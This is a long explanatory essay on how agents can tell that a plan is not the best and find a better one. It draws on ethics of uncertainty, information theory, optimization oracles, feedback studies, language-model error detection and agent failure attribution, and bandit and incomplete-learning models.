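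In a later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), Zimmerman agreed that a conscientious Harry would choose E. He kept the premise about conscientious people and changed the prospective view. On the revised view, what people ought to do depends only on evidence they have used, not on conclusions they could have drawn but didn't. Harry hasn't worked out any probabilities for the treatments, so choosing E need not be wrong.

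The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two odd results of Zimmerman's revised view. In the first, an agent in a hurry picks the safer of two options. When she later has a moment to think about what she already knows, she sees that the risk is tiny and the other option better. She would naturally say that her first judgement was mistaken, but on Zimmerman's view it was correct, and her obligation changed while she was thinking. In the second, she asks a better-informed adviser which option to take. Either answer will be true once the adviser gives it, because she will then have good reason to believe it.

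Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, agrees with Zimmerman that what people ought to do depends on their epistemic situation, but thinks Zimmerman focuses on the wrong body of evidence and so deals badly with advice from people who know more.

Zimmerman's revision makes it easier for an agent to know that it is doing what it ought, but only by lowering the standard. The reviewer observes that people who wanted to know only their obligations in this sense would never have to gather evidence, because they could discard their unjustified beliefs and consult the rest. A conscientious person who looks things up and asks for advice wants to know more than that, and so does the nurse when she asks whether training is the best she could do.

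### Whether expected value is any easier to find

Some philosophers prefer expected value to actual value because people can calculate it when they can't foresee what will happen. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that the act with the highest expected value is harder to identify than the act that is actually best. Jill would have to know everything on Moore's list to identify the act that is actually best. To identify the one with the highest expected value, she would have to know every *possible* outcome of each option, with its value and its probability on her evidence, and then do the arithmetic.

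Feldman goes through these steps to show that Jill would fail at each one. A website he consulted listed at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and different doses and combinations bring her options to well over a million. He defines an outcome as a complete way the world might turn out. In one outcome, the patient takes a painkiller, feels better the next morning, and fathers a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill has no idea what numbers her evidence supports for that outcome's value and probability. Using her own opinions instead wouldn't help, because she has never thought about most of the possible outcomes.

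The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart accepted that people often have to use imprecise methods, and sometimes toss a penny. Feldman answers that a defender of the objective view can say the same. If guessing is an acceptable way to find the act that is best in expectation, it should also be acceptable for finding the one that is actually best.

The two cases are not quite equal, though. Jill can see that B is better than A in expectation without listing every way the world might go, provided that she has no reason to think the distant consequences favour A. But no amount of thought will tell her whether A is better than C in fact. A short argument can also sometimes cover a vast number of plans, as it did for Pollock's 300 blocks. Feldman's argument is stronger when the claim is that B is the best in expectation of everything Jill could prescribe. She would need to rule out a million alternatives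 to know that, and she has considered only three.

Feldman also separates doing what is best in expectation from choosing responsibly. A doctor who has been drinking gives up on his calculations and hands over the first bottle he finds, which happens to be the treatment with the highest expected value. Another doctor checks every sum twice, but a burst of solar radiation makes his calculator malfunction and he prescribes the wrong treatment. Only the first doctor deserves blame. Feldman recommends different methods for different situations, such as asking an expert, following conventional morality, or tossing a coin when little is at stake. He would reserve calculation for unusual cases with few options and known success rates.

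### When second best is worth having

Mason defends the prospective view by starting from what the agent values. If goodness is what matters, a partial cure is worth nearly as much as a complete one, and it would be irrational to risk John's life for the difference. She does not claim that everyone can use the view, and she does not rely on the conscientious person, who in one sense hopes to do what is in fact best and in another hopes to do what is rational.

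She contrasts this with "bestness fetishism", the view that only the best possible outcome is worth anything. Suppose a tennis player has one strategy that will win her many points but lose the match. She also has two others, one that will win the match and one that will lead to a crushing defeat, but she doesn't know which is which. If only winning matters, she should gamble on one of those two. Jill would likewise have to gamble on drug A or C if a complete cure were worth 1 and every other outcome 0, because A and C would each have an expected value of 0.5 and B would have an expected value of 0. An agent who knows that its plan is not the best therefore needs to know how much it values outcomes that fall a little short of the best.

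Mason uses the same point to reply to Graham. To decide whether to commit a small wrong or risk a great one, Jill needs to know *how much* worse the great one is. Mason argues that if Graham can supply those amounts, his advice is the prospective view in clumsier words. If he can only rank the wrongs, he can't say which risks are worth taking.

Mason would call the drug that cures John the best drug and keep "right" for the one Jill should give. Learning afterwards which drug was best is still useful. If Jill discovers that blood type determines which drug cures a patient, she can do better with the next one. But Mason accepts that Harry, who can't tell what is prospectively best, needs a further "ought" suited to his limits.

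### A ranked list of rules

Smith's book *Making Morality Work* (2018) proposes a series of rules for agents like Harry. An objective standard fixes which acts are right, and below it is a ranked list of decision guides. The agent follows the highest one it can use. According to Graham's (2019) review, also titled *Making Morality Work*, the first guide repeats the objective standard, the second is to maximise expected value, and the last permits any option. Jill can't use the first guide, so she uses the second and gives B. Harry can't use the second either, so he has to go further down the list, perhaps to the max-min rule. Smith's later article includes an even simpler guide, under which a mayor does what her predecessor did in similar circumstances.

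An agent can also be unsure how to rank the guides. Smith therefore adds precepts for ranking the guides, maxims for ranking the precepts, and so on without end. An agent finds guidance at whatever level its uncertainty stops. Smith concedes that an agent who is uncertain at every level gets no guidance, but expects this to be rare. Graham suspects it would be common, because people tend to be less sure about more abstract questions. Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, goes further and argues that no moral theory is usable by everyone, even among agents who know all the moral facts.

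Smith and Graham also disagree about whether the guides' advice is moral. Graham treats the "ought" in "Jill ought to give B" as one of rationality. Even a devil could use it in choosing a plague over an earthquake because the plague would cause more suffering. Smith answers in *Moral Decision Guides* that Jill morally ought to give B even if she doesn't care about morality. The nurse can leave this dispute aside, because she is asking what serves the values she already has.

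Graham prefers to say that a moral standard can be correct even when people can't use it. Rosenqvist, in another review of *Making Morality Work*, suggests as a compromise that being usable makes a theory more important or useful but doesn't make it true, much as Newton's law of gravitation is useful although it is false.

Graham also thinks that uncertain people can use an objective standard more often than Smith allows. Suppose that pressing a button has a 50% chance of doing some good and a 50% chance of doing nothing. Someone who wants to do what is in fact best can press it, because pressing is never worse than not pressing. Jill can use the same reasoning to rule out giving John no drug, since B is better in both situations. The reasoning does not help her choose among the three drugs, because none of them is better than another in both situations. To choose between B and either of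 the others, she has to weigh a certain 40 against a chance of 50.

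## From hearing that a plan is not the best to knowing what to change

Harry's colleague told him only that leaving the tremor untreated was not the best choice, so he still had two treatments to choose between. The more options an agent has, the less it learns from being told that one of them is not the best. Suppose the nurse has 1,024 possible plans, exactly one of them is best, and she has no reason to favour any. A friend who knows which plan is best tells her that hers is not, which leaves her with 1,023 candidates.

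Information theory measures what she has learned in *bits*. One bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. Narrowing 1,024 plans down to 1,023 takes very little information, and narrowing them down to one takes much more:

$$\log_2\frac{1024}{1023} \approx 0.0014 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2\frac{1024}{1} = 10 \text{ bits}.$$

The nurse can find the best plan with ten yes-or-no questions if each one halves the number of plans that remain. She could number her plans, ask whether the best one is among the first 512, and keep halving. If she instead submits plans one at a time and hears only "no", she needs 512 refusals to rule out as many plans as her first question would.

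Good questions are easy to find if her plan consists of ten separate yes-or-no choices, such as whether to visit clinics on Saturdays. These choices make 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible plans, but a friend who judges them one by one leads her to the best plan in ten answers. This works only if each choice is right or wrong regardless of the others, so it would fail for the ambulance and the driver, which are useless without each other.

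Learning that a plan is not the best can leave an agent less sure which plan is. Suppose the nurse gives her own plan a 50% chance of being the best and divides the other 50% equally among the remaining 1,023 plans. She then needs about six bits of information, on average, to identify the best plan. If her friend rules out her plan, she needs almost ten, because she has no reason to favour any of the remaining plans over another.

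### Knowing that a winning move exists

An agent can be certain that a better plan is available without knowing what it is. The game of Chomp, which the mathematician David Gale described in 1974, is an example. Two players share a rectangular bar of chocolate whose bottom left square is poisoned. They take turns choosing a square and eating it, along with every remaining square that is neither below it nor to its left. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

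The game always ends and has no draws, so one of the players must have a strategy that wins against any play. On any bar with more than one square, it is the player who moves first. The proof supposes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose the second player can always win.
2. Let the first player open by eating only the top right square. The second player must then have a winning reply, which is to eat from some square *s*.
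3. Eating from *s* always removes the top right square too. The bar therefore looks exactly as it would if the first player had opened with *s*.
4. So the first player could have opened with *s* and won, which contradicts the supposition.

This is known as a strategy-stealing argument, and it does not identify *s*. A player with a bar of 30 by 31 squares might plan to open by eating everything above the bottom row. Her opponent would then eat the whole row except the poisoned square, and she would lose. So she knows that her opening is bad and that at least one of the other 928 wins, but she has no witness, meaning a particular opening that she can show to be better.

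She could look for one by working backwards from the end of the game, but a bar of that size allows about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> positions. If the bar were square, she wouldn't need to search. She could eat from the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. She could then answer each of her opponent's moves in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa.

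### Which part is to blame

An agent can have good reason to trust each part of a plan while being nearly sure that at least one part is wrong. David Makinson described this in 1965 as the paradox of the preface. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes them all, but accepts responsibility in the preface for the errors that remain, because long books almost always contain some. It is reasonable for the author to believe each statement and also to believe that some are false, even though these beliefs cannot all be true.

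The paradox is awkward for anyone who holds that a person who reasonably believes several things may also reasonably believe all of them together. It is less awkward in terms of probability. Suppose the nurse's plan consists of 50 choices, that she is 95% sure of each, and that whether one is right has no bearing on the others. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, so she should already be 92% sure that something in her plan is wrong. If her friend confirms it, the chance that any particular choice is wrong becomes

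$$\frac{0.05}{1-0.95^{50}} \approx 0.054.$$

Her confidence in each choice drops from 95% to 94.6%. She now knows that the plan contains a mistake, but she still has good reason to keep each choice in it.

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made a related point about experiments in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist must also make assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

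The cases of Uranus and Mercury show how much can depend on which assumption is blamed for a failed prediction. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. When Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, he again proposed an unseen planet, but there was none. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for Mercury's path in 1915.

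The coaching trial in Uttar Pradesh had the same structure. For coaching to prevent deaths, the practices had to work, attendants had to keep to them when nobody was watching, and clinics had to have the necessary drugs. Women with complications also had to reach a hospital in time. Nobody could tell from the death rate alone which of these conditions had failed.

Duhem's problem is milder when the agent already suspects one assumption more than the others, because the failure alone can then be strong evidence against that assumption. Suppose a nurse is 95% sure that the practices work and only 70% sure that attendants follow them when unobserved, and that her plan fails if and only if at least one of these assumptions is false. If the assumptions are independent, the plan has a 33.5% chance of failing. Once it has failed, the chance that the attendants don't follow the practices when unobserved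 rises from 30% to about 90%, while the chance that the practices don't work rises from 5% to about 15%.

### A helper who always has something better

A more generous adviser, when shown a plan, would either supply a better one or report that none exists. The improvement may be tiny, and the adviser never explains it. Under certain conditions, Schulz and colleagues' method can use these improvements to find a best plan while consulting the adviser remarkably few times.

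In their setting, a plan is a list of *n* yes-or-no choices. Write *x<sub>j</sub>* = 1 if the answer to choice *j* is yes and 0 if it is no. Each yes contributes a fixed whole number *c<sub>j</sub>*, its weight, so the value of the plan is

$$V(x) = c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_nx_n.$$

Limits on time or money may rule out some combinations. The agent needs one possible plan to start from, and it can then proceed as follows:

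1. Write every weight as a binary number, with leading zeros so that all have the same number of digits.
2. Keep only the first digit of each weight. Ask the helper for improvements under these crude weights until there are none.
3. Restore the next digit of each weight. Starting from the plan just found, ask for improvements again.
4. Repeat until every digit is back. The plan that remains is best under the true weights.

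Suppose the nurse can train clinic staff (three days a week, saving six lives a year), work at a night clinic (three days, five lives) or make home visits (two days, three lives). She works five days a week, so she can't do both training and the night clinic. The weights are the lives saved, which in binary are 110, 101 and 011. She starts with no activities.

| Digits kept | Training | Night clinic | Home visits | Plans in order, with their value under these weights |
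|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | nothing (0), night clinic (1) |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | night clinic (2), night clinic and visits (3), training and visits (4) |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | training and visits (9) |

With all three digits restored, the helper reports that nothing beats training and visits. The nurse has found her best plan after three improvements.

The method is fast because each round starts close to its goal. Restoring a digit doubles every weight and then adds 0 or 1. Let *x′* be the best plan from the previous round, *x* the best plan in this one, *c′* the previous weights and *b* the digits just restored. Then *x* is better than *x′* under the new weights by

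$$2\,c'\!\cdot(x-x') \;+\; b\cdot(x-x') \;\le\; 0 + n.$$

The first term can't be positive, because *x′* was best under the previous weights. The second is at most *n*, because each of the *n* choices can add at most 1. The weights are whole numbers, so every improvement gains at least 1, and a round has at most *n* improvements. The number of rounds is the number of binary digits in the largest weight. If *C* is one more than that weight, the number of calls to the helper grows in proportion to *n* log *C*.

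Suppose there are 50 choices and the largest weight is 1,000, which has ten binary digits. The agent then needs at most 10 × 50 = 500 improvements, plus ten calls in which the helper reports that a round is finished, even though there are 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, combinations of choices. If the largest weight were a million, the limit would only double.

Much of this speed comes from the helper also answering for crude versions of the agent's values. Suppose there are ten choices with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every combination is possible. A helper who considers only the true weights could raise the value by just 1 each time, taking the agent through all 1,024 plans. If the agent instead starts with crude weights and restores their binary digits one at a time, it needs at most ten improvements.

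A friend who knows the nurse well might tell her which of two plans better serves her actual values. But in the first round, she needs a friend who can advise her as if training and the night clinic were equally valuable and home visits were worthless. To simplify her values, she must also be able to put numbers on them.

The guarantee also requires values to add up, but the ambulance and its driver have no separate weights to add. The nurse can handle this by adding a choice that counts as yes only when she has both. Fifty choices form 1,225 pairs, so if every pair could interact, she would have 1,275 choices and a limit of 12,750 improvements, which is still manageable. But if any group of choices could have its own weight, the number of extra choices would itself be astronomical and the guarantee would be useless.

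An agent may also want the smallest change that helps, rather than a new plan. Schulz and colleagues call a change *irreducible* if it cannot be split into two smaller changes that each lead to a possible plan. Moving from the night clinic alone to training with home visits can be split, because the nurse could add the visits and swap the clinic for training separately. The swap cannot be split, because taking up training without dropping the clinic would need six days a week. If a helper can find the best plan for any weights, the agent can use it to find an irreducible improvement with the greatest gain per choice changed. The number of calls to the helper is roughly proportional to *n* + log(*nC*).

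### A helper who gives only the best achievable value

Some advisers can estimate how well an agent could do but can't say how to do it. The driver with six towns might learn that the shortest trip has a length of 24, while the present one has a length of 42. The driver would then know that the trip could be 18 shorter, but not which roads to change.

Orlin and colleagues showed that this kind of information is also enough to find the best plan, provided that the helper will give the best achievable value for other weights. The obvious method fails for the six towns. It lengthens one road by a unit and checks whether the shortest trip gets longer, which would mean that every shortest trip uses that road. But 18 trips tie for shortest, and whichever road is lengthened, at least one of them avoids it. The helper would answer 24 every time, so the driver would not learn which roads to take.

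So the driver first has to break the ties. Orlin and colleagues multiply all the costs by a very large number, then add a different, much smaller amount to each. They choose these amounts so that only one of the original shortest trips is still the cheapest, by at least two units. The driver can then raise the cost of one road at a time by one unit, which is too little to make another trip cheaper. If the lowest cost also rises by one, the cheapest trip uses that road, and if it stays the same, the trip avoids it. With 15 roads between the six towns, the driver needs 16 answers, one for the altered map and one for each road. Fifty yes-or-no choices would need 51 answers. The method also works for choosing amounts, such as how many days to spend at each clinic.

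Both results depend on answers about weights other than the agent's own. An adviser with a good model of the district could tell the nurse how many lives the best plan would save if each home visit were slightly more valuable. She couldn't learn this from her clinic records, because they cover only what happened under the plans she followed.

### Feedback to people

Real feedback usually concerns one attempt at one task, and its effects vary widely. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 measured effects from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer above about two thirds of those who received none. But performance got worse in more than a third of cases. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback becomes less effective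 as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self.

Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie compared kinds of feedback in *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (2020), a meta-analysis of 435 studies of learners. Rewards and punishments, which carry little information, had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Marking answers right or wrong and supplying the correct answer had an effect of 0.46. Feedback that also helped learners understand their mistakes and monitor their own work had an effect of 0.99. These averages come largely from different studies, with different learners and tasks, so the difference may not be due entirely to the kind of feedback.

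*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) found a less clear pattern in an experiment that randomly assigned people to different kinds of feedback. The participants were 400 American adults who could not write an equation for the fencing around a field. Each worked through three similar problems. After every attempt, one group saw the correct equation, a second also read a standard explanation, and a third read the standard explanation plus a language model's account of their specific error. The fourth group had a conversation with a language model that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions.

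Neither kind of explanation was reliably better than seeing the correct equation, and the personal explanations did no better than the standard ones. On test questions like those they had practised, people who had to correct their own errors with the tutor's help scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the two groups that only read explanations. That difference was only just statistically significant, and there was no such advantage on the other test questions. The guided sessions also took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutor would not improve learning.

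In one example of this guidance, a participant had to write an equation for a rectangular yard with sides *x* and *y*, 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needed no fence. The participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked about a yard with no gate, and the participant correctly gave 2*x* + 2*y* = 500. When the tutor asked about the gate, the participant removed a whole side. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only ten feet of it, and the participant arrived at 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. Like Duhem's watchmaker, the tutor tested one part of the reasoning at a time until finding the faulty one. Across the experiment, this method led to a correct equation after 131 of 206 errors.

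Asher and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research usually favours explanations over correct answers alone, and suggest that beginners may be less able to use explanations. Their experiment also had no group that was told only "wrong". Even the group given the least feedback saw a correct equation, which they could compare with their own to work out what to change. That group rated their feedback as less helpful than the other groups rated theirs, although explanations had not reliably taught people more.

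### Finding an error and fixing it

With language models, the programs behind chatbots, researchers can study finding an error separately from correcting it, which is hard to do with people. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to simple puzzles such as putting words in alphabetical order. In one, the model made no mistake until the fourth step, when it dropped "hypochlorite" from the four words it was sorting. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake in a solution was. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found it only 53% of the time.

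The researchers then told PaLM 2 only where the mistake was. The model rewrote that step, up to eight times, until it produced something different, and continued from there. Depending on the kind of puzzle, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. Of the answers that had been right despite a faulty step, up to 11% became wrong, depending on the kind of puzzle. So for the models of 2023, finding the mistake was a large part of the difficulty.

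Tyen and colleagues' finding that models can fix errors they cannot find may not carry over from short puzzles, where a fresh attempt at one step is often enough, to longer tasks. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution even when they had a correct solution to compare it with. An agent can thus have a better plan and still be unable to find where its own went wrong. In *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), which tested models on longer mathematical tasks, even commercial models were less than 65% accurate at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Models were worse at locating the error, and worst at proposing a useful next step.

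Researchers can most easily see how much each extra piece of information helps when they plant the error themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took answers to hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, insert a single fault into each answer, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety detail. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then separately revised the faulty answers. The table gives the share of faults they repaired.

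| What the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| News that something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Instructions for fixing it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling Gemini 3 Flash only that something was wrong eliminated about a quarter of the failures that remained after a simple request to improve. Giving it instructions eliminated about two thirds. Being told "wrong" helped far more than 0.0014 bits would suggest, because the models were starting from answers that were nearly right, rather than choosing blindly among equally likely ones. Once they knew something was wrong, they could often find the fault by looking again.

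A better answer is also useful only if the agent can recognise it. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash repaired the fault with full instructions but not without them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed both versions to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which preferred the repaired one only 54.6% of the time. The revisions made with instructions mostly changed the substance, while the unaided ones more often polished the style, which the stronger model seemed to favour.

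### Which step made the task fail

The nurse's situation is more like a long project than a single puzzle. Since 2025, researchers have been studying whether language models can explain failures in such projects, using records of *agents*, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Agents often work in teams where one plans, another searches and a third checks the results. A 2025 study introduced a test called Who&When, in which models read the record of a failed task and name the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

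Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models on part of the same collection in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models found the exact step in 43% to 52% of short records, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of longer ones, which average 29. The samples were small, apparently 63 short records and 28 long ones, so the ranking of the models means little. All five were better at naming the responsible agent than at finding the step.

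Longer records are harder to diagnose. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed attempts at tasks such as programming and travel planning, averaging 156 steps each. They looked for the earliest decisive mistake that was never repaired. In half the records, at least 48 more steps followed it. One agent planning a trip mistook the nightly price of a room for the cost of a two-night stay. Later checks caught an unrelated mistake in the food budget but did not correct the room price. After fixing the food budget, an agent could easily have concluded that its plan was sound.

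With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of these records, and a new method by Zhang and colleagues found it in 24.1%. The new method retrieves suspicious steps, then compares them with earlier instructions to judge whether an agent made the mistake itself or followed a faulty instruction. With stronger models, it found the step in about 30% of a sample of 200 records.

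People found the task hard too. When two trained annotators examined the same record independently, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Annotators had hardly disagreed on the simple puzzles of 2023. In a long project, several changes might each have prevented the failure, so reasonable people can differ. Zhang and colleagues compared the annotators' answers and had two experts review the disagreements, but a model that misses the resulting official answer may still have found a step worth changing.

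Researchers can avoid such disputes by causing the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays successful attempts exactly up to a chosen step and then introduces a fault, which has produced 12,326 failures with a known origin. However, artificial faults may be easier or harder to find than those that agents make on their own.

Better diagnosis can help agents perform better. In *AgenTracer*, Guibin Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to trace failures. Its feedback improved the performance of teams of agents by 4.8% to 14.2%.

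An agent may also hold information about its failures that it does not use. Zheng and colleagues examined the internal activity of seven small models as they processed records of failed attempts, and trained a simple statistical test, a *probe*, to pick out the faulty step from that activity. For one model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the faulty step in 48% of the short records, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. Strengthening the link between the parts of the model that attended to the faulty step and the parts that produced its answer raised the accuracy of its answers to 30%. The probe had learned from examples with the faulty step marked, so some of its success may reflect that training rather than anything the model had computed. But the rise to 30% suggests that the model already held at least part of the information it needed.

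## Why experience may never show which course is best

Records of a failed attempt cover only what the agent did. To find out how another course would have gone, the agent usually has to try it, and in doing so it gives up the results its present course would have brought, as well as any time it spends thinking. The trial helps only if the agent can see how well the new course went.

Mathematicians study this predicament as the *bandit problem*, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, plays one at a time and sees only what that machine pays. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a trade-off between exploitation, playing the machine that has paid best so far, and exploration, playing the others in case they are better.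 The biostatistician William Thompson stated the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where a doctor has to choose a treatment for the next patient after seeing how only a few earlier patients responded. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) quotes the statistician Peter Whittle's recollection that the problem exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War, and that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

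*Regret* is the value an agent loses by not taking the best available action. If the best option pays *μ\** on average, and the option the agent takes in period *t* pays *μ<sub>t</sub>* on average, then its regret after *n* periods is

$$R_n = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_t.$$

An agent that spends ten periods on an option averaging 0.5, when another averages 0.8, has a regret of 3. It can't calculate this figure without knowing the averages, which it is trying to learn.

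### Giving up the better option for good reasons

An agent chooses between two options in every period. The known option always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown one gives 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. Its chance of success is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent at first thinks these equally likely. The agent weights each period's reward half as much as the previous period's. Taking the known option forever is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.

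A success is four times as likely if the unknown option is the better one, so each success quadruples the odds that it is better, and each failure divides them by four. Starting from 50%, one success raises the probability to 80%, and one failure lowers it to 20%.

The agent should try the unknown option at least once. The first trial pays 0.5 on average, as much as the known option, and it also brings information. If the trial succeeds, the unknown option will pay 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 per period on average, which is worth 1.36 if the agent stays with it forever. If the trial fails, the agent can go back to the known option, worth 1. Trying once and then deciding is therefore worth

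$$0.5 + \tfrac12\,(0.5 \times 1.36 + 0.5 \times 1) = 1.09,$$

which is more than 1.

After a failed first trial, a second would yield only 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 on average, which is 0.18 less than the known option. Even if the second trial showed for certain which option is better, there is only a 20% chance that the agent would learn that the unknown option is better and gain 0.6 by switching to it. That averages 0.12, and since the gain starts a period later, it is worth 0.06 now. The agent would give up 0.18 for information worth at most 0.06, so it should take the known option. That option reveals nothing about the unknown one, so the agent's belief stays at 20% and it never has a reason to try the unknown option again.

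If the first trial succeeds, the agent carries on. Whenever successes and failures are level, its belief is back at 50% and it tries again, and as soon as failures take the lead it gives up for good. Let *x* be the probability that failures ever take the lead, starting from level, when the unknown option is in fact the better one. With probability 0.2 the next trial fails and they lead at once. With probability 0.8 it succeeds, and failures must then draw level and afterwards go ahead, each of which has probability *x*. So

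$$x = 0.2 + 0.8x^2,$$

which has the solutions 1/4 and 1. Since successes pull further and further ahead in the long run, the agent has some chance of never falling behind, and the answer is 1/4. If the unknown option is the worse one, the equation becomes *x* = 0.8 + 0.2*x*<sup>2</sup>. Its solutions are 1 and 4, so the agent is certain to give up.

If 800 such agents each face an unknown option, and it is better than the known one for half of them, then about 100 of those 400 give it up and 300 keep it. The other 400 all give it up. That leaves about 500 agents on the known option, which is the worse course for about 100 of them. Each of the 500 has chosen as well as it could at every step, and knows there is a 20% chance that it has settled on the worse course. Economists call this *incomplete learning*.

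### Prices that teach a seller nothing

The economic study of incomplete learning began with Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), which considers a seller who doesn't know how customers respond to prices. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarises the result that such a seller, choosing from a limited set of prices, can follow the best possible policy and still never learn the true demand.

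A seller can also stop learning while new evidence arrives every day. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, the chance that a customer buys at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case, bringing in 0.544 per customer, and about 1.33 in the second, bringing in 0.533. If the seller gives the second case a probability of two thirds, the expected chance of a sale is 1 − 0.5*p*, and the price that earns most from the next customer is 1. At that price the chance of a sale is 0.5 in both cases, so no number of sales will change the seller's mind. The seller keeps charging 1 indefinitely and earns 0.5 per customer, which is 8% less than the best price would earn in the first case and 6% less in the second. Like Jill with drug B, the seller knows that this price is not the best one, because it is wrong in both cases.

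This seller looks only one customer ahead. But Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller who values what later customers could reveal, and discounts the future, can also end up at such a price. A seller who cares equally about every customer can easily escape it. Harrison and colleagues proved that a seller who sets only prices at which the two cases differ by some minimum amount learns the truth exponentially fast. They also give two simple policies whose total expected loss stays below a fixed limit, however many customers come.

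### Knowing in advance that one will not learn

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, published in December, proved a much more general result. In each period their agent chooses a number *x* within some range and observes

$$y = \alpha + \beta x + \text{noise}.$$

The agent knows that the relationship has this form, but not the values of *α* and *β*. It updates its beliefs correctly and fully accounts for how useful the information it gains will be later.

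In one of their examples, a firm can shift its advertising by an amount *x*, at a cost of *x*<sup>2</sup>/2, and then observes its sales *y*, which average *α* + *βx*. The best shift is *x* = *β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 1, but the firm believes that *α* is 1.25 and *β* is 0.5. It chooses *x* = 0.5 and expects sales of 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. True average sales at that point are 1 + 1 × 0.5, which is also 1.5, so they match what the firm expected. The firm overestimates its underlying sales and underestimates the effect of its advertising, and it earns 1.375 when it could earn 1.5. Economists call such a self-confirming mistake a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

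To discover the mistake, the firm would have to vary *x*. What it learns about *β* in a period grows with the square of the distance between its new choice and the average of its past ones. As the firm grows more confident, its choices move less, and these squares shrink so quickly that their sum stays finite. Deliberate experiments don't solve the problem. The cost of a small departure from the apparently best choice and the value of the information it brings are both proportional to the square of the departure. If the firm discounts the future at any fixed rate, the information eventually becomes worth too little to justify further experiments.

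Kaji and colleagues conclude that, for every fixed rate of discounting, an optimal agent almost always ends up with a wrong value for *β*. The exceptions, such as a *β* exactly at the edge of the firm's range, have a total probability of zero in their examples of advertising, pricing and inflation control. Since the firm knows the model and its own policy, it can work out before it starts that it will never learn the true *β*. It should still follow the policy, because any policy with some chance of learning *β* in full would be worth less to it.

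The wrong value may be very close to the right one. If the firm settles on an estimate *b*, it loses (*β* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>/2 per period, so with an error of 0.01 it loses only 0.00005. It can even make the best choice while being wrong about *β*. If *β* is 3 and the largest possible shift is 2, any estimate above 2 leads to that choice. But the error can also be large. Kaji and colleagues proved that an agent whose initial beliefs are confident enough, and close enough to a self-confirming mistake, will very probably stay near it. They simulated firms for 1,000 periods, with a true *β* of 1 and 256 firms for each set of initial beliefs. The median final estimate was 0.53 among firms that started with an estimate of 0.5, and 1.36 among those that started at 1.5.

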